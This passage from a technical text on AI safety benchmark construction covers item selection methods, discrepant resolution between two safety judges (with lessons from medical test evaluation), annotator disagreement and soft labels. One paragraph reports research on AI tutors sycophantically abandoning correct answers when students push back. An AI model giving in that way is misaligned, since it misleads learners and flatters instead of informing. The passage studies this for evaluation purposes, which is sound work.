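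With dozens of models, nearly every item that anyone fails is disputed, so a builder who wants a small set has to decide which disputed items to keep. The simplest score is the entropy of the split between safe and unsafe responses. If p is the share of models that respond safely to an item, then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An item's entropy is 1 bit when half the models fail it, 0.10 bits when one model out of 77 fails it, and 0 when all models get the same verdict. Choosing items by entropy therefore ranks failures unique to one model near the bottom, above only the unanimous items.

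Some models provide a probability for each possible answer, which allows a finer score. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P₁ to P_M be the answer probabilities of M models on one item, and let P̄ be their average. Then

JSD = H(P̄) − (1/M) Σ H(Pₘ)

The second term subtracts the models' own uncertainty. Suppose two models each give a 50% probability to both answers of a two-choice question. The average has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each model, so the divergence is 0. If one model is certain of the first answer and the other of the second, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model has an entropy of 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. When every model is certain, the divergence equals the entropy of the models' split across the answers.

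Rubinstein and colleagues justify this score with a result they call Proposition 1. Pick one of the M models at random, and let S be its score on the whole benchmark. The mutual information between S and the model's answer to item i, which is the amount by which learning the answer reduces uncertainty about S, equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence of that item. The result requires three assumptions:

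1. Every model is equally likely to be picked.
2. Any randomness in the answers comes from the choice of model. In a looser version, the models' answers may vary if the variation on one item is independent of the variation on others and of which model was picked.
3. No two models have the same score on the whole benchmark.

By the third assumption, the score identifies the model, so information about the score is the same as information about the model's identity. The mutual information between identity and answer is the entropy of the answer when the model is unknown, minus its average entropy when the model is known, which is the formula for JSD.

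The proposition depends heavily on the third assumption, which makes identifying a model equivalent to learning its score, however close the scores are. By this measure, an item that a random half of the models fail is as informative as one that separates the best half from the worst. The proposition also covers only one item at a time. If the 100 highest-scoring items all split the models in the same way, the last 99 add no information. It also covers only the M models used for the selection, so it gives no guarantee for a system like C.

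Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, also considers which models fail. The version that Spagliardi and colleagues apply to safety has a number θ for each model's overall safety and two numbers for each item. The difficulty b is the level of safety at which a model has an even chance of responding safely, and the discrimination a is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability of a safe response is

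P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The item's Fisher information, which is how much the response helps to pin down θ, is

I = a²P(1 − P)

When a model's θ equals an item's difficulty b, the item has an information value of 1 if a = 2 and 0.25 if a = 1. When θ is three units above b, the values drop to 0.01 and 0.05, because the model is almost certain to pass either item.

Unlike entropy, the discrimination parameter a depends on which models fail an item. Two items that half the models fail both have an entropy of 1 bit. If the less safe models fail one item, and safe and unsafe models alike fail the other, only the first gets a high discrimination. This helps to rank models if safety is a single trait. But a model that is very safe in general may have one dangerous weakness, for instance with requests about self-harm. Results on items that expose the weakness don't match the overall ranking, so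 IRT tends to treat these items as uninformative. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait.

### Predicting the full score

A failure rate on disputed items is far too high, but it may still be possible to work out the full score from the responses. DISCO does this by learning from models that have already taken the whole benchmark. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions, the procedure is as follows:

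1. Run 382 existing models on every question and record their answer probabilities and their accuracy.
2. Keep the 100 questions on which the models disagree most.
3. Join each model's probabilities on these 100 questions into one long list, its "signature", and compress the list to a few hundred numbers or fewer.
4. Train a random forest, a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees, to predict accuracy on the whole exam from the signature.
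5. Run a new model on the 100 questions only, and give its signature to the random forest.

The method does not directly use the new model's accuracy on the 100 questions. A simpler variant finds the old model with the most similar signature and uses that model's accuracy on the full benchmark as the estimate.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on about 40 models newer than those used for training. The table gives the average error in predicted accuracy, as well as the rank correlation between the predicted and true rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

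| 100 questions chosen | Full score estimated from | Error in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Accuracy on the 100 | 3.45 | 0.916 |
| At random | Learned mapping | 1.81 | 0.933 |
| By disagreement | Learned mapping | 1.07 | 0.987 |

The mapping accounts for about two thirds of the reduction in error, and the choice of questions accounts for most of the improvement in ranking. The 1.07-point error comes from a variant of the disagreement score that takes the highest probability any model gives to each possible answer and adds these up. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the same random forest, the error was 1.30 points.

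Running 100 questions instead of all of them takes 99.3% less computing, not counting the initial 3,284 hours on a graphics processor to run the old models. Each later evaluation saves about 8.5 hours, so it takes 389 evaluations to make up for the initial time. A developer who tests hundreds of intermediate versions of a model may run that many, and anyone who can download the old models' outputs avoids most of the initial computing. The method also needs many old models. With 30 instead of 382, the rank correlation was 0.844, worse than the 0.916 from simply marking 100 random questions.

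Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) are more sceptical of such methods. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compares 11 of them on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample and predicting the missing results by regression did better than most of the methods that select items carefully. All the methods became much less accurate for models stronger than those used to build them, and few then beat the plain average of a random sample.

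Rubinstein and colleagues checked this for DISCO by training on the weaker half of the models and testing on the strongest 30%. The rank correlation dropped to 0.892, compared with 0.874 for a random sample. They consider such a large gap between training and test models unrealistic, because developers' new models are often no better than the best existing ones. That may be true of early versions during training, but a test before the release of a leading model is likely to involve this gap, and errors matter most in that test.

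DISCO also requires probabilities for a fixed list of answers, which open-ended chatbot responses do not have. An evaluator could use the safe and unsafe verdicts instead, but 100 verdicts contain much less information than the signatures that Rubinstein and colleagues used.

### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues tested several selection methods on safety benchmarks. Their main method, which is adaptive, estimates a model's θ from the responses so far, gives the model the remaining item with the most Fisher information, updates the estimate and repeats, so each model gets different items. They also built fixed subsets, including one chosen by ranking items by entropy. They call this an adaptation of DISCO, but they took the models' scores directly from the subset, so their experiment tests DISCO's choice of items without its learned mapping.

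In each run, they held out ten models and used the rest to fit the item parameters and choose the subsets. "Agreement" is the rank correlation between the ten models' order on the selected items and their order on the full benchmark, averaged over 70 to 100 random splits of the models. The table shows the number of items at which the adaptive method first reached 0.90, except for SafetyBench, where it had not reached 0.90 when the researchers stopped at 3,000 items.

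| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

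An agreement of 0.91 is good but far from perfect. In a ranking of ten models, swapping the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on would still give 0.94.

Selection has its clearest advantage on AIR-Bench, where six chosen items rank the models much better than six random ones. With 38 items the advantage has almost disappeared, as the adaptive method reaches 0.94 and random sampling 0.93. Those 38 items are 0.7% of the benchmark, so random sampling also makes it unnecessary to run more than 99% of the items. Most of the saving comes from the benchmark having far more items than are necessary to rank the models.

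On HarmBench, a random sample does as well as the adaptive method or slightly better. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, selecting items beats random sampling only for very small sets. At 19 items, agreement is about 0.71 with selection and 0.46 with random sampling. Random sampling reaches 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needs. This may be partly because only 29 models were tested on SafetyBench, which left 19 models for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of more than 11,000 items. But WMDP also had 29 models, and there the adaptive method did slightly better than random sampling.

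Before choosing fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues discard items whose verdicts have a variance of 0.01 or less across models. The variance is p(1 − p). With 82 models, the most they had, a single dissenting model gives a variance of 0.012, so the rule removes only unanimous items. Removing these items cannot change the order of the models used for the selection, as the proof for two systems showed. It can change the rank of a later model, because the discarded items may include some that only the later model fails, like the 300 that only C failed.

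A subset that agrees with the full benchmark may still not represent how people use chatbots. AIR-Bench covers 314 detailed risk categories, and a six-item subset can test at most six of them. Even a subset that exactly reproduced the benchmark's ranking would also reflect its equal weighting of items. As described earlier, weighting four AIR-Bench categories by their frequency in real chatbot exchanges reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

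### Choosing what people should label

All these methods assume that somebody has already judged many models' responses to every item. When people do the judging, the builder wants to avoid this expense. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, instead use an automatic metric to predict which items will separate the systems, and ask people to label only those.

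Their test data come from a yearly shared task in machine translation, in which people score the systems' translations. If mₛ is the metric's score for system s on an item, m̄ is the average over all systems and M is the number of systems, one way to choose items is by the variance

V = (1/M) Σ (mₛ − m̄)²

This measures disagreement in graded scores, as entropy does for safe and unsafe verdicts. Another method picks the items on which the systems' translations differ most, which requires no quality metric. A third picks the items on which a quality metric ranks the systems in nearly the same order as on the whole test set.

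Zouhar and colleagues calculated how many labels each method needs to match the ranking accuracy of a random sample. Choosing items with a typical ranking needed 71% as many labels, choosing diverse translations 77%, and choosing by variance 81%. Choosing the hardest items, those with the lowest average metric scores, needed 85%. When the researchers predicted difficulty from the source text alone, choosing the hardest items needed 7% more labels than random sampling. Hard items also tend to take people longer to label.

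Zouhar and colleagues measure their saving of up to 29% against a random sample that gives equally good results, while the 99% savings reported for MMLU and AIR-Bench are measured against the full benchmark. Comparison with a random sample is a fairer measure of what selection adds.

The saving depends on the metric. Older metrics that count matching strings of text did no better than random selection, or did worse. Even a good metric fails to penalise some kinds of error. If one system makes such an error, its translations get normal scores, the items do not stand out, and people never see the error. An automatic safety judge would create the same problem if builders used it to choose which responses people check, because unsafe responses that it misclassified as safe would be less likely to be checked.

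## Checking labels only where judges disagree

A second automatic judge can catch some of the unsafe outputs that the first misses. The builder runs both judges on every output, accepts the label wherever they agree, and sends only the disputed outputs to an expert. If the judges agree on 97% of 10,000 outputs, the expert has 300 to read. The other 9,700 labels become gold labels without human review, including any that both judges got wrong.

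Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They used it to measure the accuracy of a new test when the only test available for comparison was imperfect. A benchmark builder has the same problem when comparing a new safety judge with an established one that also makes mistakes.

### Two judges that miss the same outputs

Suppose 100 of a system's 10,000 outputs are unsafe. An established reference judge and a new judge each catch 80 of the 100, and for simplicity, neither flags any safe outputs. An expert resolves every disagreement between them correctly, which is optimistic, since some disagreements reflect different values and have no single right answer.

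The new judge catches 80% of unsafe outputs, which is its true sensitivity. The sensitivity that the builder measures depends on how many misses the two judges share. If their misses are independent, they share 4, because the new judge misses a fifth of the 20 outputs that the reference judge misses. The second column of figures shows the results if they share 15.

| Unsafe outputs | Independent misses | 15 shared misses |
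|---|---|---|
| Caught by both judges | 64 | 75 |
| Caught only by the new judge | 16 | 5 |
| Caught only by the reference judge | 16 | 5 |
| Missed by both | 4 | 15 |
| Sent to the expert | 32 | 10 |
| Found in total | 96 | 85 |
| New judge's apparent sensitivity | 80 of 96 (83%) | 80 of 85 (94%) |

The expert never sees the outputs that both judges miss, so they count as safe. If s is the new judge's true sensitivity and m is the share of unsafe outputs that both judges miss, then

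apparent sensitivity = s/(1 − m)

The tested system also looks safer than it is, because the builder finds only 96 or 85 of its 100 failures.

Misses that the judges share can look like progress. In the second case, the judges disagree less, the expert has a third as much to read, and the new judge scores 11 points higher, even though it is no better than in the first case.

The errors of leading models used as judges have a correlation of 0.42, so two language models probably share more misses than they would by chance. If their misses on unsafe outputs had the same correlation, the judges in the example would share about 11 of the 20 misses each makes, and the new judge would appear to catch 90% of the unsafe outputs.

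### The dispute in medicine

Discrepant analysis became common in evaluations of tests that detect chlamydia by amplifying its genetic material. The traditional method, growing the bacteria in a culture, rarely gives a false positive but misses many infections. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2002) explain in *C. trachomatis and N. gonorrhoeae Test Performance When Used for Screening* that when a new test detects an infection that culture missed, a comparison with culture counts the correct result as a false positive. Most evaluators therefore used additional tests to check the specimens on which the two methods disagreed.

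Green, Black and Johnson (1998) partly defend discrepant analysis in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. They found that, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, it biases estimates of specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) only slightly, and generally less than treating culture results as correct does.

In the two-judge example with independent misses, 16 of the new judge's 80 flags are unsafe outputs that the reference judge missed. Anyone who treated the reference judge as correct would conclude that a fifth of the new judge's flags were false alarms, when none were. The expert's check corrects this error completely.

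The same check does not improve the estimate of sensitivity. Measured against the reference judge alone, the new judge catches 64 of 80 unsafe outputs, or 80%, which is the correct figure. Resolving the disputes raises the estimate to 83%. If both judges miss the same 15 unsafe outputs, the estimate is about 94% both before and after the check.

Green and colleagues are more cautious about sensitivity too. They conclude that the accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depends critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive. In the version they studied, evaluators recheck only specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture, so they accept all of culture's positives. Suppose the reference judge flags 0.1% of the 9,900 safe outputs, or about 10, and nobody rechecks them. They count as unsafe outputs that the new judge missed, which lowers its apparent sensitivity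 from 83% to 75%. Unsafe outputs that both judges miss raise the estimate, while the reference judge's false alarms lower it, and the builder doesn't know which effect is larger.

Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the Bias Associated with Use of Discrepant Analysis*, found that discrepant analysis usually makes a test look better than it is. The size and direction of the bias depend on the accuracy of the new test, the test it is compared with, and the test that resolves disputes. The share of abnormal specimens also affects the size of the bias, particularly for sensitivity when that share is low. This is a concern for safety benchmarks based on ordinary use, where unsafe outputs are rare.

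Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant Analysis*, rejects the method altogether. He disputes the claim that it does little harm to specificity, using a published example to argue that it can substantially overstate both sensitivity and specificity. He also argues that, on principle, a new test should play no part in deciding who is infected. Discrepant analysis breaks this principle because the new test's results help determine which specimens evaluators check again.

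The two-judge example supports Green and colleagues on false alarms, provided the reference judge rarely raises any and the expert is reliable. But it does not support using the method for sensitivity, which matters more in a safety benchmark because a judge with low sensitivity labels unsafe outputs as safe.

### What the disputed cases can reveal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), advises manufacturers not to use results revised by discrepant resolution. It illustrates the problem with 220 invented patients:

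| New test | Older test | Patients | Truly infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. An evaluator who retests the nine disputed patients with a perfect method finds that the new test was right about eight of them. If the evaluator then corrects the older test's results, agreement rises to 219 patients, or 99.5%, and the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 infections (98%). In fact it detects 44 of 51 (86%), because six infected patients tested negative on both tests and one uninfected patient tested positive on both.

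Retesting can turn a dispute into an agreement but can't create a new dispute, so apparent agreement never falls. The FDA points out that even settling the disputes by coin flip would raise apparent agreement. In this example, it would rise to about 98% on average.

If the expert is reliable, the disputed cases show which of two tests is right more often, but not how their error rates compare. On the nine disputed patients, the new test made one error and the older test made eight. Adding the seven errors they share gives totals of 8 and 15, so the older test makes about twice as many errors, not eight times as many. Sets of items on which two systems disagree have the same limitation.

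In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared a new test for 22 respiratory viruses and bacteria with an established one. They used a third test to check the 86 results where the two differed, and it matched the new test in 55 cases and the established one in 31. They published these figures but did not reclassify any results, reasoning that the third test could not establish which result was correct because it had its own limits and they had used it only on disputed specimens.

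Reclassification would have made the new test look much better at detecting rhinoviruses and enteroviruses. The new test found 172 of the 188 cases that the established test found, or 91.5%. If Tai and colleagues had used the third test to resolve the disagreements, the figure would have been 174 of 177, or 98.3%.

### Auditing the labels on which judges agree

If an expert can't check every case, the FDA suggests checking all the disputed cases and a random sample of the agreed ones. Because the sample is random, its error rate is an estimate of the error rate among all the agreed cases.

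Suppose two judges agree that N outputs are safe. An expert checks n of these, chosen at random, and finds that k are unsafe. Then

estimated shared misses = N × k/n

The builder adds this estimate to the number of unsafe outputs already found, and divides the number the new judge caught by the total. In the example with 15 shared misses, the judges agree that 9,915 outputs are safe. If the expert checks 1,000 of them and finds 2 unsafe, the estimate is about 20 shared misses, and the new judge's estimated sensitivity is 80/(85 + 20), or 76%. If the expert finds 1, the estimates are about 10 shared misses and 84% sensitivity. Both sensitivity estimates are much closer to the true 80% than the 94% from checking only the disputes.

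An audit of this size still leaves a lot of uncertainty. The expert has about a one in five chance of finding no unsafe outputs among the 1,000, and the estimate would then stay at 94%. Finding none would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as 28 shared misses, and so with a sensitivity as low as 71%. Even if the expert checked 5,000 outputs, the estimate of 15 shared misses would have a standard error of nearly 4. According to a 2003 draft of the FDA guidance, the sample may have to be so large that checking everything would be simpler.

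Auditing takes less work when unsafe outputs are more common. If the same 100 unsafe outputs were in a set of 1,000, the judges would agree that 915 outputs were safe. Checking 300 of those would give a standard error of about 5.5 shared misses, compared with 11.6 from checking 1,000 in the larger set. Because failures are rare in a frequency-weighted set, both finding them and verifying the labels take a lot of work.

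Real judges also wrongly flag some of the same outputs, so the expert should check the outputs that both judges flag. The example has only 75 of these, few enough to check them all.

If the judges' misses are independent, a builder can calculate the number of shared misses without the audit. It equals the number of outputs that only the new judge catches, times the number that only the reference judge catches, divided by the number that both catch. In the first case, this gives 16 × 16/64 = 4, which is correct. In the second, it gives 5 × 5/75, or about 0.3, but the true number is 15. The FDA draft cautions that independence may be a poor assumption because a new test often measures the same substance as the old one. Two safety judges may likewise rely on the same cues in an output.

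A random audit also can't correct the expert's own errors. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Test Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on testing without a perfect standard. They say more research is needed on whether sampling cases where the tests agree removes the bias of discrepant analysis. However, the procedure they describe resolves disputes with an imperfect test, whereas the FDA requires the best available method. A builder who lets a third language model resolve disputes is also using an imperfect test, and that model may miss the same outputs as the first two.

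### Human review in recent AI benchmarks

The evaluated models can also influence the labels when people have the final say. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a review of labels in benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. Two people re-examined outputs after seeing the original label and explanations from the two language models being evaluated. If they still disagreed after a discussion, the final label came from a majority vote of the two people, the two models and the original label. With a yes-or-no label, the two people's votes cancel out, so whenever the models agree, their label wins. The models therefore help to decide the labels used to score them, which is what Hadgu objected to.

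Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, checked both disputed and agreed labels. Their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, tests whether an AI tutor keeps correcting a student's mistake when the student pushes back, for example by saying that the class notes support the wrong answer. Two language models judged the tutors' responses. The researchers reviewed all 530 responses on which the judges disagreed and found that the tutor had given in to the student in 520.

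Kasneci and Kasneci also reviewed 100 randomly chosen responses on which the judges agreed. In 10 of these, both judges had passed a tutor that had given in. This implies about 100 missed failures for every 1,000 agreed responses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55 to 175. If they had reviewed only the disputed responses, they would have corrected many labels and learned that the stricter verdict was nearly always right. But they would have had no evidence of the failures that both judges missed, and their estimated failure rates would have been too low.

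C-SafeQA, a Chinese safety benchmark, checks a larger share of the agreed labels. For *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 37,660 responses from four chatbots and had three language models label each one. When the three agree, people inspect a 20% sample. When they disagree, a fourth model decides, and people inspect 40% or 80% of the cases, depending on the group. Responses that nobody inspects keep the label the models gave them.

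The 20% sample can be used to estimate how many unanimous labels are wrong, but only the errors within the sample are corrected. If the three models all missed the same 100 unsafe responses, inspectors would find about 20 and leave 80 labelled as safe. A few missed responses matter most for the safest chatbots. On 538 questions without adversarial rewording, Yang and colleagues report unsafe rates from 0.93% to 3.35%, or 5 to 18 responses. Adding five unsafe responses that all three models missed would double the lowest rate, and a random 20% sample has about a one in three chance of including none of them.

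The researchers also use these labels to score seven automatic safety judges. If a judge flags an unsafe response that the labelling models all missed and nobody inspected, this is counted as a false alarm, as happened when a new chlamydia test detected an infection that culture had missed. A judge that makes the same mistake as the labelling models is scored as correct.

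## Items on which human annotators disagree

An expert can settle a dispute between two judges only if one of their labels is right, and people often disagree about what is safe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recorded this disagreement in detail in *DICES Dataset*. They had 123 people in the United States rate the last reply in each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most annotation projects use three to five raters. The DICES raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems for each conversation, and a single "yes" meant that the rater considered the conversation unsafe. A companion set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

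The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed often. Just over 60% of their 36,400 ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

Safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' would therefore raise the share of conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points, without any change in the chatbot's replies. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary traffic, because these conversations were adversarial and the researchers aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe labels.

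### Slips, unclear rules and different values

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, attribute disagreement to three causes: annotators' misunderstandings or slips, unclear rules, and differences in values. They looked for all three in DICES by inferring which rules each annotator seemed to follow. A language model marked which features each conversation contained, such as a false claim presented as fact or a chatbot that changes the subject. An algorithm then found the combinations that best predicted when a given annotator would choose "unsafe". The researchers compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

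Some annotators misunderstood the task. The instructions asked them to judge only the chatbot, but they chose "unsafe" whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Other differences arose because the instructions did not clearly cover two kinds of reply that the experts considered safe. Some annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

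Oesterling and colleagues also compared groups of annotators. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered the response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education labelled the response unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. Each example is a single conversation, and the researchers do not claim that age or education causes the difference.

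Relabelling is the right way to fix slips. If five annotators each independently have a 10% chance of a slip, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But a majority vote doesn't remove a misunderstanding that many annotators share. If most of them judge the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, their mistaken label becomes the gold label, and the builder has to correct the instructions before anyone labels the items again.

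Extra votes don't help with an unclear rule, because they only show how many people read it each way. Whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide, for example, whether changing the subject is an adequate response, and annotators can then relabel the affected items. A clear rule may still be a poor one, as with AILuminate's disclaimer rule for medical advice. When the output itself is unclear, for instance because annotators cannot tell whether a reply is sarcastic, they need more context.

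When annotators understand the task and the rule but have different values, there is no mistake to correct. The builder can keep the distribution of their answers or openly choose whose view to adopt. In practice it is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from differing values or an unclear policy. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes this policy more precise has to decide whose understanding of those words applies.

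Low agreement between labellers does not show why they disagree. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the error consistency measure for pairs of models. They treat a low kappa as a sign of an ambiguous policy or poor training, and review the cause. If the labellers agree with one another but not with the experts, Tian and colleagues suspect a shared misunderstanding. Their procedure does not separately account for differences in values, which would also lower kappa and might lead Pinterest to keep rewriting a policy that everyone already understands.

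Asking annotators to check their own and one another's reasons can help separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes the VariErr dataset, in which four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. All four then judged whether each of the 1,933 pairs of label and explanation was valid. An answer is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and probably a legitimate reading if annotators who chose differently accept it. The second round took 7,732 further judgments for only 500 items, so few builders could do this for a whole benchmark.

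Language models also disagree when they act as annotators. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the samples. The researchers expect people to disagree more, because earlier studies found that language models differ from one another less than human annotators do. The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen models, all now old, and BeaverTails has no detailed labelling guidelines. Newer models given a clearer policy might disagree less. Benchmark builders can use such conflicts to find unclear rules, but not to estimate the distribution of public opinion.

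### Majority votes and soft labels

Suppose three of five raters consider a chatbot's response unsafe and two consider it safe. A majority vote makes the gold label "unsafe" and discards the two dissenting answers. A soft label records that 60% of the raters chose "unsafe", so uᵢ in the weighted failure rate R is 0.6 instead of 1. If all responses have equal weight, R is the average share of raters who consider a response unsafe.

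The two methods can rank systems differently. In this invented example, five raters judge 1,000 outputs from each of three systems and consider all the outputs outside the table safe:

| System | Outputs that some raters consider unsafe | Failures by majority vote | Failures by soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, each according to all five raters | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10, each according to three raters | 10 | 6 |
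| C | 20, each according to two raters | 0 | 8 |

The majority vote makes A and B look equally safe and C perfect. With soft labels, A is clearly the worst and C is worse than B. Neither method measures severity, so a response with a soft label of 0.4 is not necessarily 40% as harmful as one with a label of 1. It could be seriously harmful in a way that only two of the five raters recognised.

A builder can also use soft labels to test an automatic safety judge that gives a probability for each label. Let p(m) be the share of raters who chose label m, and let q(m) be the judge's probability for that label. The Manhattan distance between them is

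D = Σ |p(m) − q(m)|

where the sum runs over all the labels. D is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for a complete mismatch. For the response that three of five raters considered unsafe, a judge that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 has a distance of |0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.6. A judge that gives it 0.45 has a distance of only 0.3, but it would get the majority label wrong. Scoring by majority vote therefore favours the overconfident judge, and scoring against the distribution favours the other.

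Soft labels from a few raters are imprecise. If 40% of a population would consider an output unsafe, the share of raters who call it unsafe has a standard error of 22 percentage points in a random panel of five, compared with about 5 points in a panel of 104. Majority votes are unstable for the same reason. The majority of a five-person panel would call this output unsafe about 32% of the time.

This imprecision also affects the choice of items. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that models trained with soft labels stopped getting much closer to the human distribution at about 10 annotators per item, but that ranking items by how much people disagree took 20 to 50. Building an evaluation set from the most contested outputs may therefore require 20 to 50 labels for each candidate. With five, the set will include many outputs that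 look contested only because of who happened to rate them.

A soft label also depends on which people the builder recruits. The DICES researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in three age groups, but 49 of the 104 whose ratings they kept belonged to Generation Z. An average over all 104 therefore gives that generation nearly half the weight.

### Scoring against disagreement in a shared task

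Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of shared tasks that score systems against annotators' differing answers. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. The 2025 edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions, used four datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. None of these four datasets concerns safety, but organisers of a safety task could use the same two scoring methods.

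In Task A, a system predicts the distribution of labels for each item. For yes-or-no labels, the score is the Manhattan distance averaged over all items. For ratings on a numerical scale, the score is the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the predicted and actual ratings are on the scale. If every annotator rates a reply's sarcasm as 1 out of 6, predicting a 2 gives a smaller distance than predicting a 6.

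In Task B, a system receives an annotator's identity and predicts that person's answer. For yes-or-no labels, the score is the share of answers it gets wrong. A system can do perfectly on Task A and badly on Task B. Suppose there are five annotators, and annotators 1, 2 and 3 chose "unsafe", but the system predicts that annotators 3, 4 and 5 did. The predicted distribution is exactly right, but the system is wrong about four of the five annotators.

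Individual answers were hard to predict for irony, where 506 people labelled social media replies, with about five people labelling each one. On Task A, predicting the distribution of answers, the best system had an average distance of 0.42, compared with 0.52 for always predicting the most common distribution. On Task B, predicting individual answers, the best system got 28.9% of the answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

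On VariErr, where the same four people labelled every item and explained their answers, the best system had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the simple rule. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the top three systems on this task all used the explanations.

The team with the best overall results found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped a great deal, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model did benefit from information about nationality and ethnicity. A safety benchmark that records only demographic groups may therefore miss much of how annotators differ. A developer who wants to know how users will react to a chatbot needs to predict the answers of new people. The results do not show whether any system could do this, because all the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data.

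### More items or more raters per item

With 1,000 labels, one rater can label each of 1,000 outputs, or 100 raters can label each of 10. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two classifiers, such as two safety judges, if the total number of labels is large enough. They assume that each item has a single correct label, the one that most of the annotator population would choose.

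Let q be the chance that one annotator gives the correct label, and let ε be the difference in accuracy between the two classifiers. If all errors are independent, the measured difference is (2q − 1)ε on average, or 0.6ε when q = 0.8. A majority of three such annotators is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the average by 32%, to 0.79ε. Using the same number of labels to label three times as many items once each improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of √3, or 73%. Three votes per item can never raise the average by more than 50%, so by this measure labelling more items is always better.

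Dorner and Hardt also name exceptions: a single label can be worse if unlabelled items are expensive, or if annotators' mistakes tend to favour the worse classifier. The second is a real possibility with safety labels. If some annotators mark a response as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, their errors favour a classifier that makes the same mistake.

The calculation changes when the goal is to match the distribution of opinions. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran simulations based on five datasets, including DICES, to find how many labels are needed to distinguish a model whose answers follow the human distribution from a noisier version of it. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough with at least one scoring method, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that more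 items help most if the score is agreement with the majority, and more raters help most if the score should reflect the range of opinion.

These simulations assumed that a new group of people rated each item. But one strict rater may label hundreds of items and shift them all in the same direction. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks who gave each rating. On a dataset of toxic comments, this raised the number of labels needed for majority-vote accuracy from 500 to 2,500, still with one rater per item.

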